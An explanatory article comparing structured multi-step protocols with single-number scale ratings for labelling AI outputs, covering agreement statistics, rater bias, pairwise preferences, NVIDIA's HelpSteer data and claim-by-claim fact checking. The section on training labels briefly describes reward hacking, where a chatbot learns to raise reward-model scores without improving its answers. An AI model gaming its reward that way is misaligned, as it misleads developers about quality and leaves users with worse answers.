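# Structured multi-step rating protocols and direct scale ratings for labelling AI outputs

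## Two ways of asking a rater to judge an AI output

People who build or study AI systems need judgements of the systems' outputs. A rater, who may be a person or another model, judges an output such as a chatbot's answer, a summary, a translation or an image. The final judgement recorded for an output is its label.

In a direct scale rating, the rater gives the whole output one number on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, with no required steps between reading and scoring. In a structured protocol, the rater makes a fixed series of smaller judgements before the overall rating or instead of it. In the fullest version, the rater works out what the output says and whether it is true (fact-gathering), judges how serious any fault is, how likely it is to do harm and to whom (impact assessment), writes down reasons (justification), and only then decides. Many projects use pairwise comparison,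 in which the rater picks the better of two outputs rather than scoring each. This can also be done with or without intermediate steps.

### What the labels are for

Much of the demand for labels comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect raters' preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given output. The chatbot then trains against the reward model's scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise errors in noisy labels. A chatbot can then learn to get high scores without giving better answers, a failure called reward hacking. The paper estimates that the share of faulty labels in public preference datasets ranges from 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77% in SHP, with HH-RLHF at 38.97%. These figures are not counts from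 rechecked labels, and the SHP estimate is somewhat suspect because choosing between two outputs at random would give an error rate of 50%.

The damage from labelling errors depends on the kind of error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li on why a model can still learn well from moderately noisy data if the data are well structured. Independent errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but errors in the same direction do not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' state while they work produce errors of this second kind, which then persist into the reward model. There is some evidence that the labelling procedure matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when their training preferences had been verified under clear protocols, although some preferences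 remained ill-defined.

To evaluate systems, researchers compare their average labels over many outputs, but the scores of two good systems may differ much less than the scores two raters give. If a harsh rater judges more of one system's outputs, that system will look worse than it is. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, cites several studies in which biased or inconsistent evaluators affected the conclusions about system quality.

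Researchers also use human labels to check automatic judges, which are language models that label outputs in place of people. The usual test is whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled whether chatbot responses committed a given violation from a rubric (a written list of criteria), with two people labelling each response. The two people agreed on 88.9% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge and the people agreed on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) applied the same test to labels for whether a chatbot had given up its position under attack. Kappa was only 0.395 between two people, on 30 items, and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The judge passed the test in both papers, but the second result means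 less because the people agreed much less with one another.

Low agreement between a judge and human raters is just as hard to interpret. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's scores with the average of three human raters. The correlation was 0.575 on image generation, where there was a clear target to compare against, and 0.156 on inventing acronyms, where raters had to say how funny they found the result. The lower correlation may be because the judge is bad at humour or because the three raters have different tastes.

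### An example: leftover rice

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to keep leftover rice, and the answer makes five claims. Four are correct: rice cools faster in a shallow dish, a lid stops it drying out in the fridge, it freezes well, and a spoonful of water softens it during reheating. The fifth claim, that rice left out overnight is safe if the user reheats it thoroughly, is false because bacteria that multiply in rice at room temperature can leave a toxin that survives reheating.

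Two raters, Ruth and Daniel, score the answer for overall quality on a five-point scale. Ruth gives it 4 and Daniel gives it 2. A reader can't tell from the scores alone why they differ. Ruth may have believed the claim about overnight rice, she may have spotted the error and thought it a minor flaw in a useful answer, or she may usually give a decent answer a 4. Anyone who wanted to settle the disagreement would have to ask her.

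The same two raters now use a structured protocol. For fact-gathering, each lists the five claims and looks them up. Ruth had believed the fifth, but she finds food-safety guidance that contradicts it, so both now record four true claims and one false. For the impact assessment, Ruth rates the possible harm as moderate because most people would recover within a day or so. Daniel rates it as serious because he is thinking of small children and frail older people, and he points out that the user asked in order to decide what to eat. For the justification, each writes a few sentences that cite the guidance and say who could fall ill. For the verdict, a project rule caps the score at 2 if the answer contains a false claim that could make the reader ill, and both record a 2.

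Ruth and Daniel still disagree about how bad the error is, but the rule keeps that disagreement from affecting the label. If the rule had capped the label at 2 for serious harm and at 3 for moderate harm, Ruth would have recorded a 3. They could also have got the facts wrong. If both had looked the claim up on the same unreliable recipe site, they would have recorded five true claims and agreed on a 5.

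### What "structured" bundles together

The protocol that Ruth and Daniel followed differs from the five-point scale in at least six respects.

| Feature | What it means for the rice answer |
|---|---|
| Smaller units | The rater judges five claims, one at a time, rather than one answer |
| Fixed questions | Every rater answers the same questions, such as "Is this claim true?" and "Could it make someone ill?" |
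| Fixed order | The rater settles the facts before weighing the harm, and gives the verdict last |
| Required evidence | The rater must find and record a source for each finding |
| Required reasons | The rater must write down why the error matters |
| A rule for combining answers (aggregation) | A false claim that could make the reader ill caps the label at 2 |

A project can easily use some of these features without the others. It can require written reasons for an ordinary 1-to-5 score, ask yes-or-no questions about a whole answer without splitting it into claims, or split the answer into claims but let the rater form an overall impression of the results.

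Real protocols usually have some of the features and lack others. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI-written peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first said whether a criticism was correct. They rated its significance, on three levels, only if it was correct, and said whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence only if it was at least marginally significant. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, sufficiently evidenced and at the top level of significance. The protocol had small units, fixed questions, a fixed order and a rule for combining the answers. It did not require the scientists to record their own sources, and comments on individual criticisms were optional.

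Kim and colleagues chose this design over a single overall rating because a reviewer might be better than another in one respect and worse in a different one, as their results showed. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, against 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were on average more significant. A single score would have hidden this difference. The scientists also gave an overall verdict on each paper's reviewers, and GPT-5.2 led the other two AI reviewers on both that verdict and the share of fully positive criticisms. But they gave the verdict after working through the individual criticisms, so it is unclear what they would have said if asked for the verdict alone.

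Experiments on rating methods usually vary one feature, such as the size of the unit being rated or whether raters must give reasons. A gain from one feature is not evidence that the full multi-step protocol works better. No published trial appears to have compared the full protocol with a single direct scale on the same outputs.

### Measuring agreement

Most of the evidence on either approach consists of agreement figures. Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters give the same output the same label, and intra-rater agreement is how consistently one rater gives an output the same label when they rate it again later. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of outputs to which the raters gave the same label.

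Raters can agree by chance, though, and they do so more often when one label is much more common than the other. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate how often two raters agree when they answer yes or no independently of each other. They agree on about 50% of items if each says yes half the time, 58% if each says yes 70% of the time, and 82% if each says yes 90% of the time.

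Chance-corrected measures try to take this into account. Cohen's kappa, which applies to two raters, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share to expect by chance. To get Pₑ, kappa takes each rater's overall habits (accepting 90% of outputs, say) and supposes that the rater applied them without regard to which output was on the screen. The denominator is the room left for agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is how much of that room the raters filled. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative if the raters agree less often than chance would have it.

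Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count Ruth's 4 against Daniel's 2 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 3. Plain kappa counts both as equal mismatches, although a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. *SoliReward* (2025) cites a trial of multi-level scores for AI-generated videos in which Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that handles more than two raters, fell below 0.1. A measure that gave credit for near misses might have shown higher agreement. For two raters, unordered labels and no missing labels, James calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa. The formulas in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* give close but not identical values, because alpha pools the two raters' label frequencies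 and adds a small correction for sample size.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. He assumed that raters guess on only some of the outputs, with each label equally likely, and that a lopsided split of labels suggests they guessed little. When nearly all the labels are the same, the correction for chance is small and AC1 stays close to the raw percentage agreement.

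An invented case shows how far these measures can part. Ruth and Daniel each accept or reject 100 chatbot answers.

| | Daniel accepts | Daniel rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth accepts | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Ruth rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers, so percent agreement is 92%. Each accepts 94% of the answers, so by chance alone both would accept 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of them and both would reject 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Pₑ is therefore 0.8872, and

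κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.29

Chance alone would produce nearly 89 agreements out of 100. Ruth and Daniel achieved about 3 of the roughly 11 other possible agreements. If they had instead both accepted 46 answers, both rejected 46, and disagreed on the other 8, with each accepting 4 that the other rejected, percent agreement would still be 92%, but Pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

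Krippendorff's alpha for the table is also about 0.29, while AC1 is 0.91. Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real labelling. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. They agreed on significance, where the labels were less lopsided, only 59.9% of the time, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.31. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 on subsets where one rater had chosen the common label every time. This follows from the formula, because observed and expected agreement are equal when one rater never varies.

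Some researchers respond by making AC1 their main measure, as Kim and colleagues did. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, which is when raters most easily agree by luck. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never say no to the same item, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. They also object to describing AC1 values with the verbal grades that Landis and Koch devised for kappa, from "slight" to "almost perfect", because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. Kim and colleagues use these grades when they call an AC1 of 0.82 almost perfect. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes the more general point that "chance" agreement is derived from a model of how raters would behave, not observed, and that different coefficients use different models.

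For labels of AI outputs, the low kappa is often a more useful warning than the high percent agreement. At least one of Ruth and Daniel rejected 10 of the 100 answers, and they agreed on only 2 of those 10. If the labels are meant to catch bad answers, 92% agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. But kappa is also sensitive here because there were so few rejections. If both raters had rejected one of the eight answers they split on, it would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. It makes sense to report percent agreement and a chance-corrected measure together, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for safety labels on which almost every answer is "no", and to add how often each label occurred and a confidence interval.

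None of these measures establishes validity, which is how well a label captures the quality the project wants to measure. Two raters who wrongly believe that reheating makes overnight rice safe may agree perfectly by both giving the answer a 5. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may come from real ambiguity in the material. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had pairs of researchers work out shared rules for rating chatbot replies of that period. Two pairs each reached high internal agreement using different rules. One pair judged how informative a reply was by how specific it was, and the other by its length and correctness.

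## How a direct scale rating is made and why raters differ

A rater who gives one number to a whole answer has to read it, form an impression of it, weigh its merits against its faults, and pick the point on the scale that seems to fit. Only the number is recorded. Raters can differ at any of these steps, and the same rater may not apply the same standard at the end of a session as at the start.

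### From reading to a number

Raters differ in what they notice. A chatbot's refusal is obvious, but a false claim in a fluent paragraph looks true until someone checks it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers whether each of 900 outputs contained each of ten kinds of error. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. Agreement (AC1) was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

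A rater's early impression of a response can also bias their later judgements of it. Hosking and colleagues included decoys, outputs the same model had written for a different request. A decoy is off topic, but its statements are as likely to be true as any others, and raters were told to judge truth regardless of the request. They still marked the decoys as having more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters who had already decided a response was bad expected to find errors in it.

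The rater then has to weigh different qualities against each other. An answer may be accurate but muddled, or clear but incomplete, and a scale for overall quality doesn't specify how much each quality should count. In the same experiment, a separate group of crowdworkers scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request lowered it much less. These raters may have cared little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors, and the regression can't separate the two explanations.

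Accuracy seems to have counted for far more in ratings that NVIDIA collected a year later. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness scores, against 0.06 between helpfulness and wordiness. NVIDIA's raters had to score every response for correctness and tick a box if it contained incorrect information, so they were less likely to overlook errors. However, the same person gave both scores, and a good or bad impression of the response may have made them more alike.

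Two raters who agree about an answer's merits may still give it different numbers. Severe raters consistently score lower than other people, and lenient raters score higher. Some raters seldom leave the middle of the scale, a habit called centrality, while others favour the ends. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters gave news summaries on 7-point scales for a 2020 OpenAI study. Three of the raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

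How harshly a rater scores can depend on what they compare the output with. *Managing Subjectivity in Data Annotation* (King, Burleigh and Smith, 2026) describes a project in which experts rated answers to questions about careers. Many scored harshly at first because they compared each answer with the one they would have written, or expected it to be perfect. King and colleagues also warn that a rater's sense of what separates a 2 from a 3 can shift over the course of a project. A team will not notice these problems unless it gives a rater the same output twice or has two people rate the same output.

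Untrained users may use little of the scale's range. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and a voice chatbot. The bot ended by asking how likely the customer was to talk to it again, from 1 to 5, and 44% answered 5. An expert reviewed 50 of the conversations rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. The customers may not have been wrong, since they had taken part in the conversations and the expert had not. But with nearly half the scores at the maximum, the ratings can't be used to tell good conversations from excellent ones.

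### Cues that have little to do with quality

A confident tone makes errors harder to spot. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an authoritative style, or in simple or complex language, and collected judgements of 1,500 outputs. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. They thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

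Overall quality scores from another group of raters had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This is weaker evidence of bias, since good answers may sound more confident. The results on factual errors are stronger evidence because the researchers could compare them with their own checks. Those results came from yes-or-no questions about one kind of error at a time, so breaking a rating into smaller questions does not by itself remove the influence of tone.

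What raters have been told about a model can also sway their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page about it. The page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed but did not close after they used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5's scores for the work people submitted rose with the model's actual capability but did not vary detectably with the description.

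In the same study, people's ratings changed more positively if the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two questionnaires) and if they had gained confidence in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of their work did not predict the change (−0.01 and 0.11). The result for expectations is close to circular, because someone who finds a model disappointing will lower their opinion of it. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores matched human judgements only loosely, so noise could have hidden a modest link. Participants also answered several questions about a model they had used for a whole session, rather than scoring single outputs. The findings matter most for labelling projects in which raters know or can guess which model wrote each output.

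### Ratings against preferences

Pairwise comparison removes the effect of strictness. If Daniel scores every answer one point lower than Ruth does, they still put the same answer ahead in any pair. Liang and colleagues argue that comparing is also easier, because raters only have to look at two outputs instead of holding a steady standard across hundreds. Two researchers who compared about 400 pairs of the film conversations agreed with a kappa of 0.83. The customers' scores contradicted the researchers' choices in roughly a third of the pairs. The rate was 45% when the scores were one point apart and 16% when they were four points apart. The scores in a pair usually came from different customers, so differences in strictness probably explain some of this.

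When the same people rated responses individually and compared them in pairs, agreement was not clearly better for the comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 prompts, each with two chatbot responses, from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 33 computer science students to rate each response from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, to say which response in each pair was better and by how much. Two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

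Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. When they kept only the direction of each preference and inferred a direction from the ratings, agreement was 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the preferences.

The two formats often gave different labels, though. A student's stated preference matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie and only 12% of cases were reversals. The items on which students disagreed sharply also tended to differ between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ratings and preferences may measure different things, but their experiment can't establish this. People also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice,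 and because no student repeated the same format, nobody can tell how much of the mismatch came from the change of format.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found more conflict. They collected 1-to-7 ratings and pairwise choices independently for 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that year. The formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs, but most of these involved a tie:

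| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats give the same result | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison ties, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 14.2% |

The reversals are still a serious problem. They make up about a third of the pairs for which both formats picked a winner.

Rating answers and comparing them in pairs can lead to different conclusions about which system is better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. Bansal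 and colleagues describe this as each format favouring the system trained on it. But a 0.7-point difference over 553 prompts is about four answers, so it's safer to say that the comparisons showed a difference between the systems and the ratings showed almost none.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 in NVIDIA's data between raters' preference for one response over another and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness scores. The correlation may be high partly because raters scored both responses just before choosing between them, and partly because the figures average several people's judgements. Even so, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the comparison picked up differences too small for a five-point scale.

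These finer distinctions did little to improve training. RewardBench tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. NVIDIA's best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0, the best trained on preferences alone scored 92.7, and one trained on ratings and then on preferences scored 93.7.

Comparing responses does not change the earlier stages of judgement, so Daniel and Ruth may still miss a false claim, be misled by a confident tone or disagree about how much accuracy matters. Comparison also means that the order of the responses may influence raters. NVIDIA's raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although the second responses may have come more often from stronger models. An answer can also win a comparison without being good, so NVIDIA let raters say that neither response was valid.

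### What a direct rating has in its favour

A direct rating takes one judgement per output. Comparing every pair among five responses to a prompt takes ten judgements, and a structured protocol may take a dozen for a single response. A direct rating also places each output on a scale that is meant to be the same for all prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained only on preferences produces scores comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

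A more basic argument for direct ratings is that nobody has a complete list of what makes an answer good. Suppose a user asks for help wording a notice of their mother's death, and the chatbot replies with accurate, complete and cheerful tips. A rater judging the whole answer will mark it down, but one scoring accuracy, completeness and clarity separately has nowhere to record the problem unless the designer thought of tone. Overall scores can reflect many kinds of error. In Hosking and colleagues' study, six of the ten kinds lowered crowdworkers' overall scores, and the other four occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs.

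Some evidence suggests that a single score can be enough for training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five rated qualities reached 92.4. The gap is small, and the raters had considered the other qualities when they judged helpfulness, so their helpfulness score was not a purely direct rating. But the result doesn't support the idea that more detailed labels automatically train better models.

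Noisy ratings can also be good enough to compare systems. Liang and colleagues accept that a large number of customer scores can show which of two chatbots people like more. But the scores can't reliably identify the individual conversations that went wrong.

### Keeping the number and reducing the variation

To try to get raters to use the scale in the same way, designers usually attach a description to some or all of its points. For the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, OpenAI's instructions capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if the summary said anything that was not in the article, and described a 4 as a summary with at least one substantial error of this kind. Such a rule makes the scale more like a structured protocol, because the rater has to look for unsupported statements before choosing a number.

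Descriptions of each score rarely remove all discretion. On NVIDIA's 0-to-4 scale for correctness, a response with "a mix of correct and incorrect information" gets a 2, which fits the leftover-rice answer with its one false claim in five. For helpfulness, a 3 means mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and a 2 means partly helpful but missing the user's overall goal. Ruth and Daniel could read both descriptions carefully and still choose different scores.

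Training is the other common way to reduce disagreement between raters. King and colleagues have raters label small samples in two or three rounds, compare their labels with those of experienced raters and discuss the differences, which sometimes leads the team to rewrite the rubric. They recommend cutting a scale to three or four points if raters can't tell neighbouring points apart. During the main labelling, two people continue to rate some of the same items, and the team stops for refresher training if agreement falls. They give no agreement figures, so their account is evidence of what practitioners do, not of how much it helps.

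Adding raters averages out individual strictness but not a blind spot that they share. A statistical model can instead estimate how strict each person is and correct for it. The many-facet Rasch model, long used in educational testing, describes the chance that a rater gives one score rather than the score just below it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

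The left side is the log-odds that rater j gives output n a score of k rather than k − 1 on criterion i. On the right, θₙ is the output's quality, δᵢ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρⱼ is the rater's severity, and τⱼₖ is the rater's threshold between the two scores. A rater whose thresholds are far apart seldom uses the ends of the scale, so the spread of the thresholds measures centrality.

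Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion and threshold terms are both 0 for the step from 3 to 4. Ruth is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, and Daniel is severe, at 0.5. The log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for Ruth and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for Daniel. If each of them gives the answer either a 3 or a 4, Ruth will choose the 4 about 82% of the time and Daniel about 62%.

In practice, the people running a project have only the scores and must estimate each rater's strictness from them. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both rate the same 50 answers, and Daniel's average is 0.8 points lower. Ruth then rates chatbot A alone and gives it an average of 3.9, while Daniel rates chatbot B alone and gives it 3.5. Chatbot A's average is 0.4 higher, but adding 0.8 to Daniel's scores puts chatbot B ahead by 0.4. The Rasch model makes a similar adjustment on the log-odds scale, for many raters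 at once. Without the 50 shared answers, nobody could tell whether Daniel was stricter or chatbot B was worse.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI systems. The T5 model had the highest raw average of the trained systems. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source and could not estimate a single version covering all of them. Separate fits do not automatically put raters' severities on a common scale, so the new ranking is weak evidence about which system wrote the best summaries.

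Daniel may score lower than Ruth because he catches false claims that she misses. The model uses only their scores, so it can't distinguish this from strictness and adjusts for it anyway. It also assumes that each rater is equally strict with every output they rate, so its adjustments would be wrong if Daniel were strict only about food safety.

### Agreement in the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer open datasets for training reward models combine several of these fixes. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through the labelling company Scale AI, scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three's helpfulness scores were more than two points apart.

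Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines, reviewed the work, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings for samples that had more than three. It reached 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters were still more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues estimate that the final dataset excludes about half of all the annotations. Agreement on coherence ended at only 0.428, perhaps because nearly every response was coherent and the scores therefore varied little.

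Agreement on preferences for the same responses rose in a similar way. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 when they also removed pairs with no overall preference.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger dataset that records preferences but no scores for separate qualities. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters, who chose among six degrees of preference and added a sentence or two of reasons. NVIDIA encouraged them to check claims online but did not require it. After similar filtering, kappa was 0.890, but groups of raters still used the scale differently. Scale AI's raters often chose "better", while those at Translated, which handled languages other than English,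 more often chose "slightly better". The two companies may have trained their raters differently, but the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

The high final figures in all three datasets are partly a product of the filtering. For example, if two raters score outputs from 1 to 5 at random, their weighted kappa will be about 0, and they will differ by three points or more on 24% of the outputs. Discarding those outputs raises the kappa to 0.50, although the remaining scores are still random. Filtering may well remove careless work and hopelessly ambiguous items, but the rise in kappa can't show that it has.

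The early figures are a better measure of how far raters agree when they judge a whole response. They are 0.465 for helpfulness ratings and 0.489 for preferences at NVIDIA, 0.48 and 0.43 for the students' ratings and preferences, and 0.47 for the overall quality of OpenAI's summaries. Neither ratings nor preferences show clearly higher agreement, though the scales and outputs differed, so the numbers may be close partly by luck.

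## Checking the facts of a response one claim at a time

Claim-level checking makes the rater judge each statement separately, because a rater who gives a single score can leave some sentences unchecked. Someone first splits the response into claims, which are statements short enough to be true or false on their own. The rater then looks for evidence on each claim, in a document the project supplies or by searching, marks the claim as supported or not, and records where the evidence came from.

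For the leftover-rice answer, Ruth's record might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rice cools faster in a shallow dish | Food-safety guidance on cooling cooked food | Supported |
| A lid stops it drying out in the fridge | Cookery manual | Supported |
| It freezes well | Guidance on freezing leftovers | Supported |
| A spoonful of water softens it during reheating | Cookery manual | Supported |
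| Rice left out overnight is safe if the user reheats it thoroughly | Food-safety guidance: the toxin can survive reheating | Not supported |

A project that scores answers by their share of supported claims would give this one 0.8. A reviewer can see which claim failed and why. If Ruth had accepted the fifth claim because it appeared on a recipe site, Daniel could find the mistake by reading one row.

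### When a source supports a claim

Raters need a shared rule for what counts as support, because a source rarely uses the same words as the response. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed asking whether a listener would accept the claim with "according to this source" in front of it.

Before checking a claim, the rater may have to add context that it leaves out. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The rater can't check that sentence on its own, so they read it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports this claim, even if it doesn't state his age.

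Rashkin and colleagues split the task into two stages. The rater first sees the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and says whether they can understand all the information in the output. If so, they then see the source and say whether it supports all of that information. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to hide the source during the first stage to keep raters strict. People who can see the source tend to forgive an unclear sentence because they can infer its meaning from the source.

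A system can score very differently on the two stages. Raters understood only 43.0% of the answers that a small version of the T5 language model gave to 200 questions from conversations. Of the answers they understood, they marked 82.6% as supported, so only about 36% of all the answers passed both stages.

Nine trained full-time raters judged conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables, with five raters for each output. Rashkin and colleagues describe the raters' agreement as moderate to high. The test measures attribution rather than truth, and the researchers leave source quality to a separate assessment, so a false claim would pass if an unreliable recipe site supported it.

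### Whole summaries against single clauses

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared claim-level checking with direct ratings on the same outputs. They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate such summaries, 37 of those asked for judgements of the whole summary, and 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries of about 200 words each. Some described the plots of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and others summarised biomedical articles from PubMed. People wrote some of the summaries, and language models of the time wrote the rest. The models for the biomedical articles copied heavily from their sources, so the researchers also tested a variant in which the models could not copy six words in a row.

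Raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports what the summary says. A true statement that the source doesn't mention counts as an error. Under direct rating, three people scored each whole summary. Under the clause-by-clause method, Krishna and colleagues split sentences into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation marks, and three people answered yes or no for each clause. Each rater's score for a summary was the share of its clauses they marked yes.

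To compare the methods, they put all scores on a 100-point scale and measured the standard deviation, roughly how far the three raters' scores for a summary typically lay from their average:

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The columns differ in their raters as well as their method, and nobody used both methods. For the science fiction stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study, whose raters had also helped to create the dataset and had scored summaries from 1 to 100. For the biomedical articles, Krishna and colleagues hired three new people to rate whole summaries, because checking clauses might have influenced the original raters. With three people in a group, one unusually harsh or lenient rater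 can account for much of the spread. The new biomedical raters were well qualified (two had doctorates in biomedical fields), so lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why they differed more.

Part of the fall also comes from averaging, since an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single score. Averaging doesn't affect agreement on individual clauses. All three raters gave the same answer for 82% of the clauses about science fiction and 74% of those about biomedicine, where random answers would have produced 25%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 and 0.53, respectively. Raters could therefore judge single clauses fairly consistently, particularly about fiction, but there are no matching figures for the whole-summary ratings.

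Both methods ranked the systems in the same order on the science fiction stories, with the summaries by people first, followed by those from the two models. The biomedical summaries with restricted copying gave a similar result. This agreement is a weak test, because two random orderings of three systems match one time in six. Still, the results suggest that checking clauses made the estimates more precise without changing which system looked best. On the biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in the correlation between human scores and automatic measures averaged 0.15 with clause-level judgements and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings.

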